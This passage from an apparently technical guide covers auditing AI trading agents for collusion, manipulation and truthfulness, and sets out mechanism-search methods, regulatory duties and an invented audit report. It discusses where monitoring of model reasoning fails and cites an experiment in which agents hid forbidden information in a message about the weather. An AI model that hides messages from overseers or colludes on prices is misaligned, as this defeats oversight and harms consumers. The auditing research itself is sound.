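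A low match score is harder to interpret. The statistical tests work only when prices vary, so a seller that holds a steady high price appears to ignore its rivals, even if it would respond at once to a rival's price cut. In one run that Lee and Park examine, three Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers all mentioned one another in their reasoning, but the tests found only one of six possible links between their prices. This may mean that the reasoning was wrong, or only that the prices were stable.

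Lee and Park's results support the conclusion that an auditor shouldn't rely on reasoning alone, but not the stronger claim in their subtitle that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect collusion". They compared how often each model expressed cooperative or competitive intent with how often it priced above or below its rival. The match was closest for the Claude models, which wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly, so someone reading their reasoning could have spotted the intent.

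Tran and Yu found the opposite problem, in which models wrote about punishment but didn't carry it out. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses when setting prices, and open-weight models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated when its rival cut prices. The mentions were still somewhat informative, since the model that made them most often was the one that retaliated, and its rate fell to 2% when only current profit counted. But an auditor who treated every mention as a threat would have wrongly accused most of the other models.

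Written plans were also a poor guide to the agents' behavior. Three of 12 final plans by GPT-5.2 agents whose only objective was current profit contained a rule to match a rival's lower price, as did six of 40 by gpt-oss-20b agents. Most of these rules applied near the competitive price, where matching is close to a best response, and the agents didn't follow them in the forced deviation tests. The bidding plans discussed earlier similarly diverged from the actual bids.

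Reading the text at scale introduces further errors. In 382,700 notes and reasoning traces by traders that had not been told to punish, the word "punish" appeared 48 times, always about the market's response rather than another trader. Tran and Yu also had a language model label a sample and compared its labels with those of two people. The model found every case of punishment that either person found, although a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms, but it found only 37% of the cases in which a trader tried to infer its rival's strategy. An auditor should have people check a sample for each behavior, because a model that detects one reliably may miss another. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so for those models Tran and Yu could label only the notes.

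### What logs are good for

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents as a financial auditor would. An agent's stated reasoning and confidence rank lowest, like a manager's assurances. Internal logs of orders, tool calls and memory come next, followed by results from rerunning or stress-testing the agent and from inspecting the model. Records from an exchange, a broker or a blockchain rank highest because the agent can't alter them.

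They illustrate this with an invented case. A false headline about an upgrade of Nvidia enters an agent's news feed, and the agent stores a positive view of the company in its memory. It then buys 2,000 shares, and 1,000 more two days later. It explains that the upgrade signals a higher price, which is consistent with everything it did. Independent records show that the feed's source never carried the headline and that the broker holds 2,800 shares for the agent, not 3,000. A memory log that records each read and write would also show that the stored view influenced the second purchase.

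In a collusion audit, input logs can show whether an agent could see its rivals' orders, which it would need to do to punish a deviation reliably. Version records show whether supposed competitors were running the same model. If an agent's notes say that it matches price cuts, the auditor can check this by finding every cut by its rival and seeing what the agent charged next. Matching wouldn't prove that the agent was punishing its rival, since an agent playing its best response would also lower its price, though by less than the rival did. Failure to match would show that the agent didn't follow its notes.

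Auditors can also use the logs to plan tests if the firm later provides a copy of the agent. The logs contain the prices, histories and memories needed to set up a forced deviation, and auditors can use the agent's notes to help choose which deviations to try. Finding the cause of a failure from logs alone is much less reliable. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Rerunning a decision with one input removed shows more directly whether that input mattered, so firms should store inputs, memory and settings in enough detail for such reruns.

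## Searching for market rules that work with learned agents

In the tests so far, the auditor kept the market's rules fixed and measured how an agent behaved under them. In automated mechanism search, a computer varies the rules to find those that best meet a stated objective. An auditor can use this search to find rules or market conditions under which a tested agent fails, or rules under which it passes. A trading firm can use the failures to decide where not to deploy its agent, and an exchange or platform can adopt the rules that work.

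### The two loops

An outer loop proposes rules and an inner loop scores them. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, set out the procedure for bidders in equilibrium. With learned agents it becomes:

1. Propose a set of rules, such as a reserve price (the lowest price at which the seller will sell), the interval at which the market matches orders, and what traders learn after each round.
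2. Put the agents in a market with these rules. Let them respond with their existing policies, or retrain them until their behaviour settles.
3. Stop any further learning and measure the objective over new sessions.
4. Check the constraints, such as a minimum revenue or a limit on traders' losses.
5. Use the results to choose the next rules to try, and repeat until the computing budget runs out.

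Steps 2 to 4 are the inner loop. To search for failures, the auditor reverses the objective, for example by maximizing the collusion index instead of minimizing it.

The outer loop should include only rules that the operator controls. Arslan and colleagues found that agents charge more when they keep the same rival. They point out that a platform can rematch traders if it assigns counterparties, but not if geography decides who competes with whom. Ten reserve prices, five matching intervals, three disclosure policies and two ways of pairing traders already make 300 combinations.

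In step 4, the auditor can check only a sample of cases. Suppose none of N sampled cases violates a constraint. By Vorobeychik and colleagues' formula, the auditor can then be confident, with probability 1 − α, that at most a share p of all cases would violate it, as long as

N ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p) − 1

For 95% confidence that violations occur in at most 1% of cases, N is 298. The formula assumes every violation rate is equally likely before sampling.

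### An example with two populations

Suppose an auction platform is choosing among three rules and wants the seller's revenue to be as close as possible to the competitive level. Some of its bidders are learners that keep no record of past auctions, and others remember recent bids. These scores are invented:

| Rule | Revenue with learners without memory | Revenue with learners that remember |
|---|---|---|
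| First-price, results kept private | 30% | 88% |
| First-price, losers see the winning bid | 96% | 55% |
| Second-price | 84% | 80% |

A search tested only on learners without memory would select the rule that shows losers the winning bid. Revenue would then fall to 55% if the platform's bidders later switched to learners with memory. Testing only on learners with memory would lead the search to select private results, which earn 30% when bidders use learners without memory.

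The second-price rule is never the best, but its worst score is higher than the worst score of any other rule. Whether to choose it depends on how common each population is. Showing the winning bid earns more on average if learners without memory make up more than about 68% of auctions. With a pass mark of 75%, the same table also gives a failure case for each population.

### Optimisation with incentive constraints

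The earliest methods had no agents in the inner loop. In 2002 Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, proposed that a computer should create the mechanism for each setting by solving an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the outcomes for every combination of reports, along with any payments. Incentive constraints require that no bidder can gain by misreporting:

profit from reporting the true value ≥ profit from reporting any other value

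Suppose a buyer values an item at 4 or 10, with equal probability. If the seller charged whatever value the buyer reported, an honest buyer would pay 7 on average, but a buyer with a value of 10 would report 4, so the constraint excludes this scheme. The best remaining scheme is a fixed price of 10, which earns 5 on average, compared with 4 for a fixed price of 4.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, in settings without payments, finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Allowing the mechanism to use randomness makes the problem tractable, and the best randomized mechanism is at least as good as the best deterministic one. But the table of outcomes still grows very fast with the number of bidders. Three bidders with ten possible values each can submit 1,000 combinations of reports, and ten such bidders can submit ten billion.

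The approach assumes that bidders tell the truth whenever they can't gain by lying. In theory, the designer loses nothing by considering only truthful mechanisms, because by the revelation principle a truthful mechanism can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any other. That no longer holds when the designer can adjust only a few settings. Vorobeychik and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which two people bid for a shared item and the winner compensates the loser. The only truthful rule in their search space has the winner pay a third of the winning bid, which gives the winner an average profit of 0.44 and the loser 0.22. They searched for the rule with the smallest gap between these profits and found that the winner should pay the loser's whole bid. Bidders then misreport, but the average profits are 0.39 and 0.28, so the gap is half as large.

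### Simulating the bidders' response

Empirical mechanism design uses simulation to estimate how bidders will respond to each candidate rule. For each rule, the designer builds a payoff table from simulated play, as in empirical game-theoretic analysis, and finds its equilibria. According to Wellman and colleagues, the first study under this name, in 2006, tested whether higher storage costs would stop traders in a supply-chain tournament from buying too many parts early on. Higher costs reduced the early buying, but no reasonable cost eliminated the problem.

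In a 2017 study, Erik Brinkman and Wellman used the method to choose the clearing interval of a call market, which collects orders and matches them together at fixed times. Take the earlier market, with buyers who value a unit at 10, 8 and 5 and sellers with costs of 3, 6 and 9. If orders trade as they arrive, the buyer at 10 may trade with the seller at 9, and the total gains can be as low as 5. If the market collects all six orders first, it can set a price of 7 and achieve the full gains of 9. But a longer interval delays trade. Traders may also change their bids in response, so the designer has to find a new equilibrium for each interval.

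This approach does not assume that bidders are truthful, but it still assumes that they reach an equilibrium among the listed strategies. Dropping the truthfulness assumption matters a great deal in some markets. In *Simulation-Based Game Theoretic Analysis of Keyword Auctions with Low-Dimensional Bidding Strategies*, Vorobeychik (2012) simulated the auctions in which search engines sell advertising positions. An advertiser that bid truthfully could more than double its profit by bidding less. A designer who assumed truthful bids would therefore be optimising for behaviour that no sensible bidder would choose.

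Solving a new game for every candidate rule is slow. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (Gatchel and Wellman, 2026) instead trains one neural network for a whole range of rules. The network takes a reserve price, the mix of strategies that rivals use and the bidder's own characteristics, and predicts what each strategy would earn. The paper tests it on an advertising auction with five bidders, four positions and ten strategies.

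They trained the network on reserve prices up to 8 and then used it to find equilibria for 300 reserve prices up to 15. For reserve prices above 8, about 2% of its proposed equilibria failed when checked by further simulation, compared with 44% for a network that ignored the bidder's own characteristics. Revenue was highest, and roughly flat, at reserve prices between about 6 and 8. A search that tried 30–50% of the reserve prices came within 2.25% of the best revenue on average. The method saves computation mostly by replacing simulations with predictions, so the auditor should still simulate the rule it selects.

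### Neural networks and generated code

Neural networks can also represent the mechanism itself. In RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019, one network allocates the items and another sets the payments. Training penalises the bidders' deviation gain from misreporting:

training score = revenue − λ × total deviation gain

Suppose one mechanism earns 0.60 with a deviation gain of 0.05, and another earns 0.55 with a gain of 0.001. Each mechanism's score is its earnings minus λ times its deviation gain. With λ = 0.5, the first scores 0.575 and the second 0.550. With λ = 2, the first scores 0.500 and the second 0.548. Training raises λ if deviation gains remain too large. The resulting mechanism is nearly strategy-proof against the misreports that training could find, but training may have missed profitable ones, and the mechanism is hard to read from the networks' weights.

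In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) have a language model write the mechanism as a short program so that people can read it. The model receives earlier programs and writes a new one. A fixing step then makes the new program strategy-proof, and a simulation scores its revenue. Programs with high scores go back to the model for further changes.

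The fixing step ensures that a bidder who wins with one bid also wins with any higher bid. Suppose a generated rule lets someone win by bidding from 0.5 to 0.6 or above 0.8, but not in between. A bidder with a value of 0.7 would understate it to win. The fix raises the price to 0.8, which removes the incentive to lie but also prevents a sale to a bidder with a value of 0.55. The search therefore favours rules that need little fixing.

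As a test, they asked for the auction that maximises revenue when bidders' values are independent, a problem Roger Myerson solved in 1981. His solution gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, unless every virtual value is negative:

virtual value = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

Here F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) is the probability density at v. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1, so the seller should set a reserve price of 0.50. With two bidders, this reserve raises average revenue from 0.333 to 0.417.

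With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the search began with trivial programs and reached Myerson's formula after about 200 rounds. GPT-4o and three other models wrote it in one or two rounds, apparently from memory. When Liu and colleagues removed the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert" from the prompt, GPT-4o had to search for the formula too. The slow run is therefore better evidence that the method can discover something than the fast runs, which, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, show only that those models had already learned the formula. The method also assumes that bidders will be truthful once the fixing step makes lying unprofitable.

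### Learned agents in the inner loop

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, still lists computed mechanisms and markets with AI participants as separate lines of research, but a few studies combine them. In *The AI Economist* (2021), one reinforcement learner set income taxes while others worked and traded in response. In a simple economy where economists already knew the best tax, the system found that tax. An auditor can test any program that searches for market rules on a problem with a known answer before using it on a new one.

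In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) trained a platform to prevent two Q-learning sellers from overcharging. The platform set a price limit in each period and hid any seller that exceeded it. In each trial of a rule, the sellers first adapted for 50,000 periods, while the platform received no reward. They then stopped learning, and for the next 30 periods the platform's reward was the consumers' gain. The best rules brought that gain close to its maximum of about 0.94. Platforms rewarded in every period, including while the sellers were still adapting, did no better than the best hand-designed rule. The inner loop therefore has to give agents time to adapt before it scores a rule.

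Brero and colleagues stopped their experiments after 50,000 periods, before the sellers had finished training. The sellers were still choosing prices at random about 60% of the time. This matters little for a rule that permits only the lowest profitable price, because such a rule leaves sellers no room to collude. An auditor should retest any looser rule with fully trained sellers.

An exchange that can't copy its traders' agents could adjust its rules on the live market. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a method that needs only the traders' observed actions. It tests whether some set of preferences could make those actions socially optimal, measures how far they fall short, and changes the rules to shrink the gap. If the traders are not in equilibrium, the method still improves the outcome of their current behaviour,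 but it doesn't establish that the new behaviour is stable. It also fits the rules to the strategies in the data, so it offers no protection against other strategies.

### Searching for failures

In *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) searched for conditions under which a simple trading rule performs badly. Under this rule, a coin toss decides whether the buyer or the seller names a price, which the other must accept or reject. Suppose the seller has no costs and the buyer values the item at 1 or 3, with equal probability. If the seller names the price, it will ask for 3 and lose half the sales, so the average gain from trade is 1.5 out of a possible 2. The trade always happens when the buyer names the price, because the seller will accept an offer of almost nothing. The rule therefore achieves an average gain of 1.75,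 or 88% of what is possible.

Economists once conjectured that the rule always achieves at least half of the possible gains. In 2021 researchers found counterexamples, and in the strongest one the possible gains were about 2.02 times those achieved. Cai and colleagues searched for a higher ratio with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. Each program generated the probabilities of the seller's possible costs and was scored by the resulting ratio. Starting from evenly spread costs, the search found a case where the rule achieved gains of 0.594 out of a possible 1.232, or about 48%, which is a ratio of 2.0749.

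The search worked best when it varied only one distribution at a time. Evolving the buyer's and seller's distributions together was much slower and never found a ratio above 2.07. Holding the new seller's distribution fixed and then evolving only the buyer's raised the ratio to 2.08. The search can't show that 2.08 is the worst case, and the best proven guarantee allows a ratio as high as 3.15.

An auditor could use the same approach to vary the number of traders, the reserve price or the share of trend followers until an agent fails. The evidence will be weaker than in this example, because Cai and colleagues could calculate the score exactly and assumed that traders choose optimal prices. With learned agents, the auditor has to simulate each case, and the search will favour cases that scored badly by chance. Rerunning the worst cases with new random seeds rules out most of these. Undoing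 the search's changes one at a time then shows which of them caused the failure.

If the search finds nothing, the auditor needs a positive control, such as an agent built to fail under one unusual combination of rules.

### Rules that fit only the agents used

Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested whether learned tax rules still work when the workers change. They trained each tax policy with workers of one level of risk aversion and scored it with others. The scores multiply a measure of equality by total income:

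| Tax policy | Tested with workers at 0.11 | Tested at 0.23 | Tested at 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 527 | 326 | 162 |
| Standard formula | 597 | 381 | 189 |
| Learned with workers at 0.11 | 683 | 253 | 140 |
| Learned with workers at 0.23 | 628 | 386 | 123 |
| Learned with workers at 0.27 | 603 | 339 | 137 |
| Learned with a worst-case objective | 646 | 375 | 164 |

The policy trained at 0.11 was the best for those workers, but at 0.23 it did worse than having no taxes, which is clear evidence of overfitting. At 0.27, even the policy trained with those workers did worse than having no taxes, so the low scores there come from the search failing to find a good rule rather than from overfitting.

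Rules can also overfit to market conditions. Brero and colleagues' simplest learned rule was a single fixed price limit. When costs rose above that limit, sellers could no longer charge a profitable price without being hidden from consumers, and the consumers' gain fell to zero.

Agents may also change after the rules take effect, whether because firms retrain them or because the new rules make a different kind of agent more profitable. Gatchel and Wellman show how easily new strategies can upset a result. They built some by letting a bidder switch among the original ten strategies according to its value. These earned enough against the equilibria at the best reserve prices that bidders would abandon those equilibria. The best reserve price may therefore change, and finding it requires a new search that includes the added strategies.

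Incentive constraints don't solve this problem, because they describe a bidder's best choice, which a learned agent may not make. Optimisation also tends to leave rational bidders almost indifferent. At a price of 10, the buyer with a value of 10 gains nothing by buying. The optimisation assumes that it buys anyway, but a learner might buy only half the time, which would cut the seller's revenue from 5 to 2.5. A price of 9 would give the learner a reason to buy and earn the seller 4.5.

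In other cases, the rule remains nearly optimal but doesn't produce the predicted result. GPT-4o's sealed second-price bids averaged 88% of its values. If both bidders in Myerson's auction bid 88% of their values, the reserve price of 0.50 would bring in 0.362 instead of the predicted 0.417. The best reserve price for such bidders, 0.44, would raise revenue only to 0.367.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that automated mechanism design still mostly assumes known objectives, a finite list of actions and a fairly stable environment. A language model that trades on news, and that its vendor can update at any time, fits none of these assumptions well.

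### Remedies and their cost

The easiest way to check whether a rule works beyond the agents used to choose it is to keep some agents out of the search and test the rule on them. These agents should differ from the others in their algorithm or model family, since new seeds of the same agent may share its weaknesses. The auditor should use them only once, because if the rule fails and the auditor chooses another, those agents have become part of the search. Even then, the test doesn't show how the rule works with kinds of agent that the auditor didn't include.

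The final test needs new random draws as well. If 100 rules all have a true score of 80, and each measurement has a standard error of 3, the highest measured score will be about 87.5 by luck. The same problem arises when auditors try many wordings of a rule, as with the twenty texts in *Engineering Simplicity*.

Retraining the agents under every candidate rule helps predict how they will adapt, but it multiplies the computation needed. Brero and colleagues' search covered only two sellers and five possible prices, cut from the usual fifteen to make it feasible. It still took 18 hours on one processor core and 50 million periods, enough for about 1,000 trials. With two prompted language models playing 300 periods per trial, 1,000 trials would take 600,000 model calls, even without training. An auditor can save time by screening rules with fixed policies and retraining agents only for the best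 few, but this may discard a rule that works well only after agents adapt.

Training under more varied conditions can also help. Brero and colleagues made sellers charge random prices in 40% of the scoring periods. A rule that could adjust its limit to current prices then worked much better when costs rose, and still reduced overcharging at the original costs. The training did not help a rule with a fixed limit, because no one limit suited both low and high costs.

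A worst-case objective chooses the rule whose lowest score is highest:

best rule = max over rules of [min over plausible responses of score(rule, response)]

Zhao and colleagues count a response as plausible if no agent could gain more than ε by deviating. They train agents to harm the designer's objective as much as possible within this limit, and then train the designer against those agents. Finding the worst response is computationally intractable in general, but they prove that it can be approximated well for one class of games. The version they ran replaces part of the proven procedure with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

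In the tax experiment, the worst-case policy scored only slightly lower with the original workers, 375 instead of 386, and it avoided the worst failures of the other learned policies. But with the most risk-averse workers it scored 164, barely more than with no taxes and well below the standard formula's 189. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the policy came within the margin of error of the best policy for every type of worker.

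If ε is too small, the search ignores mistakes that real agents make, and if it is too large, the search rejects good rules because of behaviour that no agent would show. The deviation gains measured in the truthfulness tests give a reasonable starting value, but the auditor has to measure them again under the chosen rule.

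## What financial rules require and how to report an audit

Trading firms in the EU and the UK have to test their algorithms before using them, including strategies that an agent has learned. The main EU law is the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), and its technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, lists the required tests and controls. The UK kept both when it left the EU. These rules mostly address faulty orders and disorderly markets, so a firm can comply and still not know whether its agent manipulates prices or colludes.

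### The tests and controls in RTS 6

The duties below come from two regulators' publications. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers ten firms that trade with their own money. The other source is a briefing by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026). The last column adds how each duty can help in auditing a learned agent.

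| Duty | What the firm must do | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | Check that the algorithm works with the trading venue's systems | Finds badly formed orders |
| Simulation test | Check that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works in stressed markets | Can cover all four properties if the simulated traders react |
| Capacity test | Show that systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months | None for the four properties |
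| Controlled deployment | Introduce the algorithm to the live market in a controlled way | Shows whether the agent behaves as it did in the sandbox |
| Pre-trade controls | Block orders that break limits on price, value, volume, messages or repeated execution | Limits the damage from a bad order |
| Real-time monitoring and kill function | Watch for disorderly trading, and be able to cancel all waiting orders at once | Limits how long a fault lasts |
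| Surveillance | Monitor trading for market abuse | Finds the kinds of manipulation that the system can recognise |

Pre-trade limits on single orders can miss a large order that an agent splits into pieces. If a firm limits single orders to 1,000 shares and its agent sells 50,000 shares in 100 pieces of 500, every piece passes. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the whole order as well as to the pieces, and to check the running total. It also expects a "hard block", which a trader can't override, and recommends a "soft block", which warns the trader before the limit is reached.

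The FCA found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, but their simulation testing was less consistent. Some firms tested few scenarios, and some focused on whether the algorithm worked and addressed misconduct mainly through surveillance after the trades. The FCA wants firms to consider misconduct throughout development and testing.

Relying on surveillance to catch misconduct is riskier with a learned agent, because its builders may not know that it has learned to spoof. Surveillance may also miss the spoofing, since the FCA found that some firms had invested too little in their systems and that a few people sometimes had to handle a large volume of alerts.

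An auditor can also learn less than it seems from two of the practices that the FCA praises. Some firms test their algorithms on records of past market stress, but the traders in those records can't react to a misleading order. Others begin live trading with small pilot trades, but an agent that can place only tiny orders has little chance to move the price. Finding no manipulation in a pilot is therefore weak evidence that the agent won't manipulate the market when it can place larger orders.

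### Strategies, changes and AI

ESMA published its non-binding briefing on 26 February 2026 to make supervision more consistent between countries. The briefing defines an algorithmic trading strategy as a set of decision logic, run through one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined trading objective autonomously and results in observable behaviour. Each strategy must be testable and distinguishable from others. ESMA warns that without a common definition, one firm may treat its trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy while another claims to have thousands.

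This definition is hard to apply to a language-model agent, because the same model may make markets under one prompt and trade on news under another, and a customer's risk setting can change its trades. The sensible reading is that each combination of prompt, objective and settings that produces distinct behaviour is a separate strategy and should be tested.

ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if an algorithm chooses the price, quantity or timing of an order, so the rules apply to an agent even if a person approves every order. They don't apply to an algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic.

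Firms must retest after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed or outside provider, and moving into a new instrument. A vendor's update to a language model would also fit the definition. The firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys. Firms may find these duties difficult to meet, because the FCA found that those using outside algorithms relied on their vendors' simulation tests.

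ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if an agent keeps learning and its orders grow by 2% a week, no single week's change looks important, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times as large. A firm can catch this by comparing the agent with the version it last tested, not last week's version.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI specifically, but ESMA points to two existing duties that cover it. First, firms must review their algorithms every year and write a validation report, which supervisors should check for the firm's use of AI. Second, compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the algorithms work, so ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. To meet this second duty, a firm should rely on behavioural tests rather than the agent's own account of its reasoning.

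The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for now because algorithmic trading is not on its list of high-risk uses, though the list comes up for review every year. Transparency duties may apply if an agent deals directly with people.

### Where the law leaves tacit collusion

Competition law targets agreements, and learned agents can keep prices high without one. In the UK, the main prohibition covers agreements and "concerted practices", meaning knowing coordination that falls short of an agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), published in March by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, goes through four ways in which algorithms could be involved:

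| Scenario | Example | Position in UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Software carries out an agreement | Two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to do it | Illegal |
| Rivals share an algorithm or data hub | A vendor uses several rivals' confidential data to recommend prices | Can be illegal even if the rivals never contact each other |
| Predictable agents | Algorithms follow a price leader and punish deviations | Prohibited only if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice |
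| Autonomous agents | Profit-maximising systems learn to coordinate without anyone intending it | The CMA describes the risk but states no separate rule |

Before running any collusion test, an auditor should establish what information the agent receives. Suppose two dealers buy the same agent from one vendor and both end up quoting wide spreads. If the vendor's model draws on both dealers' confidential quotes, the dealers may be breaking the law. The same spreads may be lawful if the two copies see only public prices.

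The CMA can also open a market investigation, and may be able to remedy the effects of coordination without establishing that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. A forced deviation test could be useful evidence in such an investigation because it shows how the agents keep prices high, whatever their owners intended.

Goldstein and his co-authors object to enforcement's focus on communication and shared intent. There is a strong case for looking at behaviour instead, but it matters which behaviour is prohibited. A ban on punishing rivals would miss the learners in their high-noise market, which held back by mistake. A limit on calibrated regret could catch those learners, but it would also penalise a firm whose agent simply trades badly. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to prohibit high prices themselves or only a way of sustaining them.

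For firms that use language models, the CMA says that a traditional audit of the algorithm may not be enough. It suggests testing how changes in the wording of prompts affect the agent and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Testing the wording is well supported, since a single sentence in the prompt changed the prices that GPT-4 agents charged. The instructions not to collude need testing in each case. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocuous message about the weather.

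### Whether existing controls are enough

The Bank of England insisted for years that existing frameworks could deal with AI risks, according to Seers in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. It had good reasons for that view. The rules apply to firms and their orders whatever technology produces them, firms can't pass responsibility to a vendor, and hard limits work even if the model fails. Use of AI was also modest, and Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

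The argument is convincing for faulty orders but much less so for collusion and manipulation. Members of a trading cartel place smaller orders than competing traders do, so a limit on order size would not stop them. Spoofing orders can also stay within every limit. Herding is a problem because each firm sets limits only for itself. Twenty firms that each sell 3% of a day's volume may all be within their limits while together selling 60%.

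The Bank's position has since moved. In a speech on 30 June 2026, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person check every action is unlikely to be realistic. She raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. The Bank is also running experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub to find out which agent design features lead to herding. These are questions and experiments so far, and Breeden agreed that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

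By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA's June 2026 horizon scan of emerging technology warns that AI may manipulate how people judge what is true, exposing consumers and firms to new kinds of fraud. An agent that trades and posts messages could mislead investors in the same way.

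In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, held a public forum on trading agents on 28 October. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that the CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, asked whether developers should have to register, who is responsible for what an agent does, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. He also said that agents built on similar models might make correlated trades, but that agents could give small traders risk-management tools that only institutions have now.

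The agenda contained discussion questions but no regulatory decision, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views. US auditors therefore have no new standard to test against so far.

### What an audit report should contain

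None of these regulators prescribes a test for all four properties. An EU or UK firm can still use an audit as evidence in its annual validation report. The audit report should contain enough detail for another auditor to repeat the tests:

1. **Agent.** The version, prompt, settings, limits and date, and whether the agent was still learning. The report should also name the person who can switch it off.
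2. **Access.** Whether the auditor had the training set-up, a sandboxed copy or only records.
3. **Market model.** The rules, the benchmarks and the measured price response to test orders.
4. **Other traders.** Their number and type, and whether any were copies of the audited agent.
5. **Runs.** The number of sessions, market conditions and separately trained agents.
6. **Smallest detectable effect.** With n measurements whose standard deviation is σ, the earlier sample-size formula gives 3σ/√n.
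7. **Controls.** The results for the positive controls and placebos.
8. **Verdicts.** One for each property, with the limit that the auditor set before the test.
9. **Conditions for retesting.** These should include changes in the market as well as changes to the agent.

The limit should reflect how much harm the firm or regulator will accept. A simple rule is to fail the agent if the whole 95% confidence interval is beyond the limit, and to pass it if the whole interval is within the limit. A fail also requires that the test finds no fault in a placebo without the fault, and a pass requires that the test detects the positive control. Any other result is inconclusive.

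The verdicts shouldn't be averaged into one score, because good bidding doesn't make up for spoofing.

### An example report

Heron is an invented agent that trades one stock in the order book and in a sealed-bid closing auction. All the figures below are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Heron 3.2, a deep reinforcement learner, tested on 1 December 2026 with learning switched off |
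| Access | Sandboxed copy with its surrounding software; no training set-up |
| Market model | Order-book simulator and a separate auction; an order four times as large moves the simulated price 2.3 times as far, compared with about 2 in real markets |
| Other traders | 50 scripted traders, ten of which react to waiting orders; a second copy of Heron in the collusion test |
| Market conditions | 40 simulated days, from calm to highly volatile |
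| Not covered | Other stocks, competitors' learned agents, learning after deployment |

The auditor used one main measure for each property. A full report would add pricing error and liquidity under efficiency.

- **Efficiency:** the share of possible gains from trade that the market loses when Heron replaces a scripted truthful trader.
- **Truthfulness:** the deviation gain in the closing auction, as a share of the profit available.
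- **Manipulation:** the share of Heron's profit that disappears when other traders can't see its waiting orders.
- **Collusion:** how much one copy increases its orders for each extra unit that the other copy is forced to trade.

| Property | Limit | Runs | Smallest detectable effect | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2 points | 400 pairs | 0.6 points | 0.3 points (−0.1 to 0.7) | Pass |
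| Truthfulness | 5% | 10,000 auctions | 1.5% | 2% (1% to 3%) | Pass |
| Manipulation | 10% | 3,600 pairs | 6% | 62% (58% to 66%) | Fail |
| Collusion | 0.20 | 400 pairs | 0.38 | 0.10 (−0.15 to 0.35) | Inconclusive |

| Property | Positive control | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Random trader: 6.0 points | Another truthful trader: 0.1 points |
| Truthfulness | Bidder with a true gain of 6%: measured as 5.6% | Equilibrium bidder: 0.2% |
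| Manipulation | Scripted spoofer: 96% | Scripted honest trader: 3% |
| Collusion | Trader scripted to respond by 0.30: measured as 0.25, not detected | Trader that ignores its rival: 0.02 |

The passing result on truthfulness covers only the alternative bids that the auditor's search tried. The simulator somewhat exaggerates the effect of large orders, which could inflate the manipulation result. But even the lower end of the interval is almost six times the limit, so a modest correction is unlikely to change the verdict.

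The collusion result of 0.10 is below the limit, but it doesn't count as a pass because the test couldn't reliably detect even the trader scripted to punish its rival. At a standard deviation of 2.5, detecting a response of 0.20 would take about 1,400 pairs of runs.

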